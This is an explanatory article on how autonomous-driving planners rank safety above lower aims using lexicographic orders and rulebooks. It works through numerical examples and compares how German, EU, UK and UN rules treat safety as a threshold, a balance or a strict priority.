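# Safety-first objective priorities in autonomous driving: how lexicographic constraints are used and what they guarantee

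## What does it mean for safety to come strictly first?

A self-driving car has to avoid collisions, obey traffic law, make progress and ride comfortably, and these aims often conflict. Safety-first prioritisation settles such conflicts in advance. Engineers rank the aims, and the car's software may give up any amount of a lower aim to protect a higher one, but never the reverse. The usual mathematical form of such a ranking is a lexicographic order, which works like alphabetical order in a dictionary. "Axe" comes before "bad" because a comes before b, regardless of the letters that follow. Likewise, a manoeuvre that is better than another on the top-ranked aim ranks above it, however slow or uncomfortable it is.

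Such conflicts can arise in ordinary driving. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives the example of a highway with a 65 mph limit where most people drive at 80. A car may raise the risk of an accident whether it keeps to the limit or breaks the law to match the traffic.

### From sensors to a trajectory

Engineers have traditionally split driving software into perception, prediction, planning and control, according to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Perception uses sensor data to detect lanes, vehicles and people. Waymo's driverless taxis use three kinds of sensor for this, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026): lidar, which measures shape and distance with lasers; cameras, which capture signs and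 the colour of traffic lights; and radar, which tracks speed and works through rain and fog. Prediction estimates where other road users will go. Planning selects a trajectory, meaning the path and speeds the car will follow over the next few seconds, and control turns that trajectory into steering, throttle and braking.

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme called model predictive control to drive a car in simulated traffic. The planner looks 3 seconds ahead in 15 steps of 0.2 seconds. The car drives the first step, and the planner then starts again from the new position with fresh information. Each round of planning took about 0.38 seconds on average, longer than the 0.2-second step, so this version is fast enough only for simulation.

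Many newer systems replace most of the pipeline with a neural network that engineers train as a whole, from camera images to trajectory. For example, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) outputs a little over six seconds of driving as 64 points, a tenth of a second apart, and took 99 milliseconds to do this in road tests. Because the output is still a trajectory, someone has to decide what makes one trajectory better than another. Engineers can apply a ranking of aims directly, in a planner that compares candidate trajectories, or indirectly, through the network's training. They could also use it in a final check. Waymo runs a separate validation layer on board that tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law before the car drives it.

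### Violation scores and three ways to combine them

Planners commonly rank trajectories using violation scores. Each trajectory gets one score per aim, which is zero when the trajectory fully satisfies the aim and grows as it falls short. Researchers call an aim with such a score a "rule", even when it concerns comfort or punctuality, not law.

The way a rule scores violations affects what a car does once it has to break the rule. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with a speed limit of 45 km/h in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, which describes the method behind the cars of nuTonomy, a self-driving company. The crudest score is 0 if the car always stays below the limit and 1 otherwise. If the car has to break the limit for a second, slowing down again doesn't improve this score, because a minute at 90 km/h scores the same as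 a second at 46. A better score is the time the car spends above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest using the kinetic energy that the crash transfers to human bodies, so that braking improves the score even when the car can no longer avoid the collision.

An invented example will serve for the rest of the section. A car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow street. The top rule is to stay at least 1.5 m from every person and object, and its violation score is the number of metres missing. The second rule is punctuality, scored in seconds of delay. The planner has found two trajectories:

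- Trajectory A waits until the street widens. Its clearance violation is 0 m and its delay is 9 s.
- Trajectory B squeezes past at 1.3 m. Its clearance violation is 0.2 m and its delay is 2 s.

The most common way to choose is a **weighted sum**. The engineer multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results, and the planner picks the option with the lowest total. With a weight of 10 per metre of missing clearance and 1 per second of delay, A's total is 10 × 0 + 9 = 9 and B's is 10 × 0.2 + 2 = 4, so the planner picks B. With these weights, a metre of missing clearance counts as much as ten seconds of delay, so B's 0.2-metre shortfall counts as two seconds, which is less than the seven seconds B saves.

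An engineer can change this result by raising the weight. Any weight above 35 per metre makes A the winner here, but at a weight of 40, a trajectory that loses 0.1 m and saves seven seconds would still beat A. Whether any finite weight is safe against every such pair is a separate mathematical question. Halder and colleagues add practical objections: good weights change from one traffic scene to another, people misread them, and scores in different units often need rescaling before the weights are meaningful. Wongpiromsarn raises a more basic objection in Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal*. In a weighted sum, safety is "just another factor to trade off", and because the total is a single number, it is hard to see which trade the car made.

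Under a **hard constraint**, no reduction in delay can compensate for a clearance violation. The engineer requires every trajectory to have zero clearance violation, and the planner minimises delay among those that meet this requirement. The planner chooses A because it is the only one that does.

A **lexicographic order** also removes the exchange rate, but it compares trajectories instead of admitting or rejecting them. Number the rules from 1 (most important) to $n$, and write $v_i(x)$ for the violation score of trajectory $x$ on rule $i$. Then $x$ is strictly better than $y$ when there is some rule $k$ such that

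$$v_i(x) = v_i(y) \text{ for all } i < k, \quad \text{and} \quad v_k(x) < v_k(y).$$

To compare two trajectories, the planner goes down the list of rules to the first one on which they differ and prefers the trajectory that does better on it. Lower rules don't affect the comparison. If the trajectories don't differ on any rule, they are equally good. A and B differ on the first rule, 0 m against 0.2 m, so the planner chooses A without comparing the delays, and would do so even if waiting took nine minutes.

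So far the hard constraint and the lexicographic order choose the same trajectory, as they will whenever some available trajectory fully satisfies the top rule. Now a van edges out of a driveway, and both trajectories violate the clearance rule, A by 0.3 m and B by 0.5 m. For simplicity, the delays stay the same.

| Method | Before the van appears | After the van appears |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (10 per metre) | B, with 4 against 9 | B, with 7 against 12 |
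| Hard constraint (zero violation) | A | no solution |
| Lexicographic order | A | A, with 0.3 m against 0.5 m |

The hard constraint now rejects both trajectories and returns nothing. The lexicographic order still returns A, which breaks the clearance rule less.

### When every option is bad

An optimisation problem can have no solution, but a moving car always follows some trajectory. At 50 km/h it covers almost 14 metres every second. If the software sends no new command, the car keeps rolling, and that trajectory has its own violation scores, quite possibly the worst of any available. Censi and colleagues therefore use no concept of infeasibility. When all the outcomes are terrible, the car has to "choose the least catastrophic option", and the specification should define which one that is.

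An example from Iowa State University involves a pedestrian who steps off the kerb. The car can brake and perhaps hit the person, or swerve and perhaps hit an oncoming car. If "cause no harm" is a hard constraint, neither choice satisfies it, so the constraint gives no basis for choosing between them. Wongpiromsarn makes this argument there, but also calls safety "a hard limit that the system never crosses". The two remarks are consistent only if "limit" means that the planner never trades safety for a lower-priority objective, even though it cannot guarantee that a safe option will always exist.

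Lexicographic planners still use hard constraints for the car's physical limits. In the experiments of Halder and colleagues, acceleration and braking are capped at 8 m/s², and the planner considers no trajectory that would need more. Obstacles are not hard constraints. *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction. It treats bounds on the controls as constraints and obstacles as rules with scores, because a car can hit an obstacle and the planner has to be able to measure how bad that would be.

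Minimum-violation planning chooses the trajectory that breaks the rules least, in order of priority. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) presents an early version for cars. In its example, the right-hand lane is blocked, and the car can reach its destination only by breaking the rule to stay in that lane. It should break that rule but still obey the rule against collisions. The planner takes the trajectories that reach the destination, keeps those with the lexicographically lowest "level of unsafety", and picks the fastest of these. Because the car must arrive, the planner cannot keep it stopped just to avoid breaking rules. Later planners often treat progress as another rule in the priority order.

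Halder and colleagues do that in a similar scene, a car approaching a broken-down vehicle. They rank avoiding collisions first, making progress second and staying in lane third, and grade each violation on a short scale of whole numbers. Four of their trajectories show how the comparison runs:

| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 |
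| Passes and stays out of its lane | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Keeps its lane, makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Keeps its lane and collides | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The rows are ordered from best to worst. The colliding trajectory comes last, although it makes more progress than the one above it and never leaves its lane. Putting safety first fixes only the top priority, so the winner also depends on how the second and third objectives are ordered. If staying in lane ranked above progress, the third trajectory would win and the car would remain behind the wreck.

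In practice, such a planner is a fallback. Halder and colleagues place it after a normal planner, which looks for a trajectory that satisfies every rule, and an optional repair step, which tries to fix a trajectory that breaks a rule. Minimum-violation planning takes over when both fail, perhaps because another driver has broken the law, the rules are too strict for the scene, or the software relies on a false assumption. Since the resulting trajectory breaks rules on purpose, they want a human operator or an automated verifier to approve it, with an emergency manoeuvre ready if approval is refused.

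The examples above use a total order, in which every rule ranks above or below every other. Work throughout the field also uses preorders, which allow ties and can leave some pairs of rules unranked, such as avoiding property damage and avoiding harm to animals. A set of rules with a preorder is called a "rulebook".

The other refinement is a tolerance, a margin within which two scores count as equal. Halder and colleagues point out that without one, a trajectory with scores of 3.005 and 100 beats one with 3.006 and 2, because even a difference of 0.001 on the higher-priority rule outweighs any difference on the lower one. One remedy is to set a threshold and count only the excess above it, as *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) does for risks. With a threshold of 0.25 m in the cyclist example, A and B tie on clearance before the van appears, so B wins on delay.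 After the van appears, A exceeds the threshold by 0.05 m and B by 0.25 m, so A wins. A tolerance in effect allows a small, capped trade of safety for speed, so choosing its size is itself a safety decision. It is hard to do without one, because almost every manoeuvre carries some risk and exact ties on safety are rare.

### The order of sacrifice and the number of crashes

A strict ranking guarantees that, among the trajectories the planner considered and on the scores it computed, it will not choose a worse result on a higher rule to get a better one on a lower rule. This does not guarantee few crashes, which is a separate claim that needs different evidence.

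The scores can be wrong even when the planner applies its ranking perfectly. Trajectory A has a clearance violation of zero because the software predicts that the cyclist will ride straight on. If the cyclist swerves, the real distance may be half a metre or nothing. If the sensors miss the cyclist, the cyclist does not affect any score, and B appears as safe as A and faster. Ranking also does not improve the trajectories themselves, so if the planner has found only bad ones, it will choose a bad one.

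Ranking safety first cannot correct a wrong forecast, as one of the simulations by Halder and colleagues shows. Their planner assumes that every other vehicle keeps its present velocity. At a busy junction, an impatient driver is waiting and shows no sign of moving, so the planner sends the car across. Four planning steps later, after 0.8 simulated seconds, the driver cuts in front and the car has to brake hard. Collision avoidance ranked above every traffic rule and above comfort the whole time, but the car got through because it planned again a moment later and had enough room to brake.

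A car that uses a weighted sum but has good perception and prediction may crash less often than one that ranks safety strictly first without error but has poor sensors. An engineer can verify the order in which a planner gives up its objectives by checking its mathematics or a log of its scores and choices. Measuring the crash rate takes many miles of driving, and that rate depends on perception, prediction and braking as much as on the ranking.

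## Who asks for safety to come first, and whose safety do they mean?

Nearly every official text on self-driving cars puts safety first in some sense, but few require a ranking of objectives. "Safety first" can refer to three demands.

A threshold sets a minimum level of safety, such as posing no unreasonable risk or driving as safely as a competent human. A balance requires that self-driving cars lead to fewer total injuries than human drivers would have caused. Strict priority puts safety first in a lexicographic order and applies to every decision.

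Suppose ordinary drivers injure ten people in every ten million miles, careful drivers eight, and a self-driving fleet six. The developer finds a more aggressive way of merging that saves passengers time but raises the fleet's injuries to seven. The fleet is still safer than both careful and ordinary drivers, so a threshold or a balance would allow the change, but strict priority would not.

### Germany's ethics rules

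The official text closest to a strict ranking is *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), from Germany's federal transport ministry, BMVI. It contains the twenty rules of a commission that the ministry appointed in 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, led the commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car-industry managers.

The German Rule 2 first describes safety as a strict priority: "The protection of individuals takes precedence over all other utilitarian considerations." ITF's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report from the OECD's transport forum, repeats much of this wording in a section headed "Safety first, all other utilitarian considerations later". But Rule 2 then lets authorities license automated cars only if the cars promise less harm than human driving, "a positive balance of risks". Rule 3 accepts whatever risk the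 technology cannot remove, as long as that balance is positive.

Rule 7 sets a strict priority, but only for emergencies. When a car cannot escape a hazardous situation despite every precaution, human life "enjoys top priority", and the software must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person. Elsewhere in the report, the commission adds that when no person is in danger, protecting highly developed animals should take priority over avoiding simple property damage. Together, these priorities form a lexicographic order of people, then animals, then property.

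The commission knew that this order of priorities could lead to bad outcomes. Hitting a road tanker counts as property damage but could cause an oil spill, and other property damage could cut off a city's electricity. It kept the rule because programmers could apply it with existing technology and because it seemed likely to prevent the most accidents in most cases. These reasons support it as a good rule of thumb rather than an absolute principle.

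The ranking doesn't cover choices between people. Under rule 8, a choice between one life and another depends too much on the situation to be programmed in an ethically unquestionable way. Rule 9 forbids distinctions by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and forbids "offsetting" victims against one another. Under the same rule, though, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

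The commission reconciled the two parts of rule 9 by comparing such programming to compulsory vaccination. Programmers write the software before anyone knows who will be hurt, so if it lowers the risk to every road user equally, it is at that point in everyone's interest, including that of the person it later harms. Once a car faces particular people, the commission would not let it sacrifice one to save several. Its members could not agree on what the car should do when several people are already in danger and it can only limit the number of deaths.

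The commission also declined to put safety above everything in public policy. It wrote, "There is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom," when discussing whether a driver may overrule a safer machine. The German Cabinet later adopted an action plan to implement the commission's results, according to Traffic Technology Today.

### European and British law

EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of driving systems for fully automated vehicles. It requires the system to "give the highest priority to the protection of human life". This requirement, which reads like strict priority, is the last of four abilities in a list that also includes keeping to safe speeds and avoiding disruption to traffic. A later clause sets a threshold for the vehicle as a whole, which must be "free of unreasonable safety risks" compared with similar transport services. The manufacturer defines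 the acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data, the performance of careful drivers and the state of the art. A planner with a strict ranking would fit the priority clause well, but the clause doesn't specify how the priority must be implemented, so a manufacturer could argue that a very large weight on human life also fits.

Campaigners have also sought a higher safety threshold. In comments on draft rules, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) asked for acceptance criteria above the level of safety that recent accident data show for the same service or area. That change would not rank any objective above another.

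In March 2026 the EU added rules for cars that park themselves. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) leaves the priority clause unchanged but adds that a self-parking car "shall avoid all collisions" with anyone or anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in its path. This hard constraint is plausible because the speed limit is 30 km/h, and a car braking at 8 m/s² from that speed stops in a little over four metres.

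*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) reports that an expert group advising the European Commission made 20 recommendations in 2020 and treated dilemmas as an extreme case of ordinary risk management. The group also wanted vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, to be protected about as well as everyone else. This goal fits none of the three demands, because it concerns how to distribute risk rather than how much to allow.

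*Statement of safety principles* (2024), section 2 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, requires the transport secretary to write principles for judging whether a car can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for their use to make Great Britain's roads safer overall.

In June 2026 the government published a draft of ten principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026). Obeying traffic law is the first and minimising risk to road users is part of the sixth, but the order isn't a ranking, since the minister must have "particular regard" to all ten. The department rejected a standard above careful and competent driving because nobody had defined one, it would go beyond the international rules, and it might delay cars that would make the roads safer.

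The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. For some years, self-driving cars will not cover enough miles in Britain to show statistically whether they meet such a target, and collision figures are available only after the minister has had to decide. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

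### The UN rules in 2026

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules consist of a UN Regulation, for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and a parallel Global Technical Regulation, which takes effect only through national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator, explains that each signatory starts its own process and may conclude that it cannot adopt the text.

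The central requirement is again a threshold. The draft regulation, as quoted by the Department for Transport, requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers have some freedom in applying this standard. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent driver as a general concept and asks each manufacturer to explain how it uses the comparison. The draft regulation sets no numerical performance limits, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley. The manufacturer presents a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the car is free from unreasonable risk.

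Two clauses that Sidley quotes sound more absolute. The car's driving "shall not cause a collision", and when it cannot avoid one it "shall aim to mitigate its severity". How strict the first clause is depends on what counts as a "cause". Under a proposal from the engineering association SAE, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a manufacturer whose car has a collision during testing would have to analyse the root cause and, where its system played a part, show how it has dealt with the problem. Another working paper, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, objects to listing every collision as a failure to meet the rules, because the automated car doesn't cause some collisions and cannot avoid others, such as when someone suddenly appears in front of it.

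The same part of the draft regulation includes a duty not to disrupt traffic unreasonably. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes guidance that Britain proposed on this duty. Under that guidance, slowing for traffic lights or waiting at an unprotected turn would not break the duty, even though other drivers have to adjust their speed. A car that stopped at every slight doubt might well break it, and a strict ranking with safety on top could produce such a car if the ranking had no tolerance for small risks.

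The UN Regulation is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says the EU will probably then add it to its own approval rules. It also notes that the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving as of May 2026.

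| Text | Threshold | Balance | Strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| German ethics rules, 2017 | – | "positive balance of risks" | People before animals and property, in unavoidable hazards |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | "free of unreasonable safety risks" | – | "highest priority" to human life, with no method given |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | "careful and competent human drivers" | Safer roads overall | – |
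| UN draft rules, 2026 | "competent and careful human driver" | – | – |

Companies differ in the same way. nuTonomy's engineers published a method for ranking rules. Waymo compares its system with a threshold, an ideal driver who never tires or loses attention. It also publishes comparisons with human crash rates, which are relevant to the balance.

### The case for ranking safety strictly

If the law mostly requires developers to meet thresholds and balance competing goals, they need some other reason to adopt a strict ranking. One reason is that people can understand it. After an incident, the developer can explain that the car waited because the faster trajectory left the cyclist less room. An explanation based on a weighted sum persuades only people who already accept the weights.

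A strict ranking is also easier to audit. In rule 12, the German commission asks for programming guidance that is as transparent as possible, open to the public and reviewed by an independent body. A ranked list of aims is short enough to publish and debate. Auditors can search the car's logs for choices that break the ranking, and one such choice proves a violation. They can check the arithmetic of a weighted sum just as exactly, but correct arithmetic doesn't show that the car never traded safety for time.

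The moral argument for a strict ranking is that a weighted sum puts a price on life, often one that nobody chose. Suppose a planner treats a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone as equal to one second of delay. A death then counts as much as a million seconds of delay, or about eleven and a half days. If a passenger's time is worth a cent a second ($36 an hour), that puts the price of a life at $10,000. Multiplying the weight by a thousand only raises the price to $10 million. A strict ranking sets no such price, although societies seem to accept some risk in exchange for mobility, since they set speed limits above walking pace.

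The last argument for a strict ranking is that it makes concessions to commercial pressure easier to see. Passengers notice a slow or jerky ride but almost never notice a slightly higher risk. They also have a selfish interest in cars that protect them whatever the harm to others, which, as Geisslinger and colleagues point out, gives manufacturers a reason to favour passengers over everyone else. With a weighted sum, engineers can give way to this pressure a little in each software release without any single change looking like a decision about safety. A strict ranking would require them to move comfort above safety on a list that outsiders can read.

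A published ranking protects against commercial pressure only if the company also publishes its tolerances and scoring methods, because it can change these under pressure without changing the order of the rules. For example, widening the clearance tolerance from 0.25 m to 0.35 m allows the car to drive with less clearance.

### Whose safety goes at the top

"Safety first" leaves open whose safety comes first, and in some planning research it is the car's. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes risk as potential harm to the automated vehicle from uncertainty about its surroundings, and finds that existing planning research neglects the perspectives of other road users. The paper proposes a planner that can switch between these perspectives.

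Two strict rankings can both put safety first and still lead to opposite decisions, depending on whose safety they rank highest. For example, a car on a narrow road might have an oncoming lorry on one side and a cyclist on the other. Keeping close to the cyclist carries a risk of 1 for the passenger and 6 for the cyclist, in some common unit. Moving towards the lorry changes these risks to 2 and 3. If the passenger's safety ranks first, the car stays close to the cyclist, and would do so even if the cyclist's risk were 600. If the cyclist's safety ranks first, the car moves towards the lorry.

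EU law does not allow passengers' safety to come first. Under Regulation 2022/1426, as published on EUR-Lex, the protection of people outside the car "shall not be subordinated" to the protection of people inside. Manufacturers should take road users' vulnerability into account and may not weight lives by personal characteristics, but none of these provisions puts pedestrians above passengers.

The German commission likewise did not require passengers to sacrifice themselves. But under its rule 9, people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice bystanders who don't. This presumably protects a pedestrian on the pavement, but not another driver.

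Britain's draft principles aim to reduce risk for everyone while "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The German condition is much stricter, allowing programming that reduces the number of victims only if it lowers everyone's risk equally. Taken literally, that would rule out a change that cut pedestrians' risk by twice as much as passengers', even though nobody's risk rose.

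Priority can also depend on fault. Some rankings put avoiding at-fault collisions above avoiding other collisions, so the car gives priority to the people it would be to blame for hurting. But blame is hard to judge in a fraction of a second. Geisslinger and colleagues contrast a pedestrian who runs into the road out of carelessness with one who is running for their life, and a camera may not be able to tell the two apart.

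A single top-priority rule could cover everyone's safety, but its score would have to combine the harm to several people into one number. Adding the harms up, as Censi and colleagues' measure of crash energy can do, lets a smaller harm to one person offset a larger harm to another. Scoring only the worst individual harm avoids this, but then injuring one person scores the same as injuring five equally badly. A developer could leave the people unranked, but the car would still have to take one of the trajectories. A strict ranking can therefore avoid trading lives for travel time and still leave open how to compare one person's risk with another's.

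### Sharing the risk by weights

Geisslinger and colleagues build their planner around that comparison. For each candidate trajectory, it calculates a separate risk for every road user, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the likely harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probabilities come from a neural network that predicts where others will go. A statistical model fitted to US crash records estimates harm as the chance of serious injury, given mass, speed, angle and point of impact. This model has separate versions for vehicle occupants and for pedestrians and cyclists, and it does not use age or sex.

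Mass matters a great deal because the model uses each party's change in speed, which is larger for the lighter party. When a 1,600 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kg with the bicycle, the formula gives a change in speed equal to 94% of the closing speed for the cyclist and 6% for the car.

The planner then combines four ethical principles in a weighted sum:

$$J_{\text{Risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

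$J_B$ is the average risk across all road users. $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between pairs of people, which penalises unequal treatment. $J_M$ depends on the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, and so gives priority to the worst-off. $J_R$ gives less weight, but never zero, to risks to people who are responsible for creating them, for example by breaking traffic law.

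A fifth principle, a maximum acceptable risk, works differently. The planner sorts trajectories into four levels of validity and always chooses from the highest level available. It allows a trajectory that exceeds the maximum only if no valid one exists, and it then minimises risk alone. Among valid trajectories, it adds the costs of risk, comfort and travel time together.

This alternative to strict ranking therefore still uses a strict ranking at its top level. It also handles small risks better than a simple lexicographic planner with a tolerance, because it gives some weight to even the smallest risk.

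They tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection that includes recorded traffic and hand-designed dangerous situations. The scenarios covered city, country and motorway roads in the US, Europe and China. They gave the ethical principles equal weights and compared the planner with a "selfish" one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. The simulated road users didn't react to the car, so the test left out the responsibility principle.

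The comparison of risks used the 100 highest values for each group of road users because most values were close to zero. Both planners that considered risk reduced it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner exposed other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to clearly less risk than the selfish planner did, and it exposed the car itself to about the same risk or slightly more. The harm in the simulated crashes mostly followed this pattern, except that pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much under the ethical planner as under the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and to the small number of crashes. The experiment shows that the planner shifts calculated risk as intended, but not that it protects cyclists from injury. It also did not test a planner with a strict ranking, so it cannot show which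 approach protects people better.

A defender of strict ranking can object to the formula itself. On the narrow road, the car might be able to pass with a risk of 1 for its passenger and 3 for the cyclist, or with a risk of 3 for both. The second option is worse for the passenger and no better for the cyclist. It raises the average risk from 2 to 3 but reduces the difference between their risks from 2 to 0. With equal weights and all else equal, the totals are 4 for the first option and 3 for the second, so the planner chooses the second. Philosophers call this levelling down. An equality weight below half of $w_B$ prevents it. A ranking that compared total risk first and used equality only to break ties would always prevent it, regardless of how an engineer set the weights.

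The defender's other reply is about who sets the weights. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the maximum acceptable risk to a future social consensus, and suggest that countries, cultures or even individuals might want different values. If individuals could choose, a passenger in a hurry could help decide how much risk a cyclist bears. A strict ranking would stop the passenger from putting the cyclist at greater risk to save time, but its designer would still have to decide how to compare the cyclist's risk with the passenger's.

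## How are driving rules ranked when they conflict?

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) uses two videos as examples of conflicting aims. In one, a scooter rider in Austin fell from the bike lane into the path of a Waymo car, which swerved into the next lane and almost into oncoming traffic to avoid hitting the rider. In the other, a Tesla drove into the oncoming lane to get around a large puddle, which the paper attributes to passenger comfort. If lane keeping ranks below avoiding people but above comfort, a car should swerve around the rider but drive through the puddle.

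nuTonomy's production software had about 15 driving rules in 2019. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Three rules are easy to rank, but hardly anyone could rank each of 200 against every other. Censi and colleagues' rulebook therefore lets engineers leave some pairs of rules unranked, while still defining exactly when one outcome is better than another.

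### When one outcome beats another

Each rule in a rulebook assigns a violation score to a whole outcome, including the movements of the car and everyone around it, so strictly speaking the score can be calculated only after the drive. To compare options in advance, a planner has to predict how other road users will move, and Wongpiromsarn has since extended rulebooks to account for the uncertainty in those predictions.

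Engineers may rank one rule above another, give the two equal rank or leave them unranked. Write $v_r(x)$ for the violation score of outcome $x$ on rule $r$, and $r' > r$ when rule $r'$ ranks above rule $r$. Then $x$ is at least as good as $y$ when

$$\text{for every } r \text{ with } v_r(x) > v_r(y), \text{ there is some } r' > r \text{ with } v_{r'}(x) < v_{r'}(y).$$

Outcome $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if, for every rule on which $x$ does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. It beats $y$ if it is at least as good as $y$ but not vice versa. A gain on one rule cannot make up for a loss on another rule of equal rank, or on one that engineers have left unranked against it. If $x$ does better on one such rule, $y$ does better on the other, and no higher-ranked rule determines which outcome is better, the two are incomparable, so neither beats the other.

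If engineers rank every rule above or below every other, the highest rule on which $x$ and $y$ differ decides the comparison, which is the lexicographic order. The outcome that does worse on that rule cannot make up for the loss, because the two outcomes tie on every higher rule. The outcome that does better on it can lose on any number of lower rules, because its gain outranks all those losses.

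Censi and colleagues also prove that the comparisons never form a cycle, with $x$ beating $y$, $y$ beating $z$ and $z$ beating $x$. Each loss must come with a gain on a higher rule. Because there are finitely many rules, moving up from one to the next eventually reaches a gain that no higher rule cancels.

### Four ways past an obstacle

Censi and colleagues illustrate the definition with a car that meets an obstacle in its lane. They use four rules and, for simplicity, score three of them as either 0 or 1.

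| Trajectory | Blockage | Clearance | Lane keeping | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stays in lane and ends at the obstacle | 1 | 1 | 0 | shortest |
| b: stays in lane and passes too close | 0 | 1 | 0 | second |
| c: crosses the lane boundary with enough room | 0 | 0 | 1 | third |
| d: does the same on a wider path | 0 | 0 | 1 | longest |

Avoiding blockage ranks highest and path length lowest. Clearance and lane keeping lie between them, unranked against each other.

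Trajectory b beats a because it does better on blockage, which ranks above path length, the only rule on which b does worse. Trajectories c and d also beat a, because blockage outranks both lane keeping and path length. Trajectories c and d differ only in path length, and c beats d because it does better on that rule.

Trajectory b does worse than c on clearance, and c does worse than b on lane keeping. Only blockage ranks above either rule, and the two trajectories tie on it. Neither is at least as good as the other, so they are incomparable. The same reasoning makes b and d incomparable.

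Incomparable doesn't mean equally good. If b tied with both c and d, then c and d would also tie, but c beats d. Under this definition, two outcomes tie only if they have the same score on every rule. Here the rulebook eliminates a and d and leaves the choice between b and c to whoever builds the car. Censi and colleagues intend this, citing the maxim that "good specifications specify little".

An engineer who wants a single answer can rank the two middle rules:

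- With lane keeping above clearance, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a.
- With clearance above lane keeping, it is c, d, b, a.

In planning experiments for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, the planned path around a stationary vehicle depended on whether lane keeping or clearance ranked higher. The path stayed in lane and passed too close to the vehicle when lane keeping ranked higher, but crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room when clearance did.

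Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and Frazzoli showed in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in February 2026 that every rulebook can be completed to give a total order that contradicts none of its preferences, as Wongpiromsarn reports in later work. An option that is optimal under the completed version is also optimal under the original, meaning no other option beats it. This is useful because many planners need a single list to work down. It also means a manufacturer can complete a public rulebook privately and still comply with it.

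According to Iowa State University, the researchers want to identify every optimal action under a set of priorities, whereas other methods compute only one. After a crash, an investigator could check whether the car's choice was in that set. In the obstacle example, the set would include b and c but not d.

### Edits that preserve earlier decisions

Engineers rarely write a rulebook all at once. Censi and colleagues imagine an international rulebook that each region and manufacturer extends, and they identify three edits that preserve existing decisions, so if $x$ beat $y$ before one of these edits, it still beats $y$ afterwards.

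**Refining a priority** means ranking two rules that were unranked, as in the obstacle example. It can settle open comparisons without changing those already settled.

**Merging rules of equal rank** replaces two rules with one whose score rises whenever either of the original scores rises. A weighted sum with positive weights meets this condition, so rulebooks can still use weights within a single level of the ranking. In one of the nuTonomy experiments, the car had to change lanes near a junction, and the planner summed a penalty for changing lanes too late and a weighted penalty for sharp turning. Changing the weight changed the path, but the sum always ranked below blockage.

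Merging can also select compromises that a strict order would miss. Suppose a fifth trajectory past the obstacle, e, isn't blocked and scores 0.4 on both clearance and lane keeping. No other trajectory does at least as well on every rule. But b wins if lane keeping ranks higher, and c wins if clearance does, so neither strict order selects e. If an engineer gives the two rules equal rank and adds their scores, e wins with a total of 0.8, against 1 each for b and c.

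**Adding a rule at the bottom** can only separate outcomes that tie on every existing rule.

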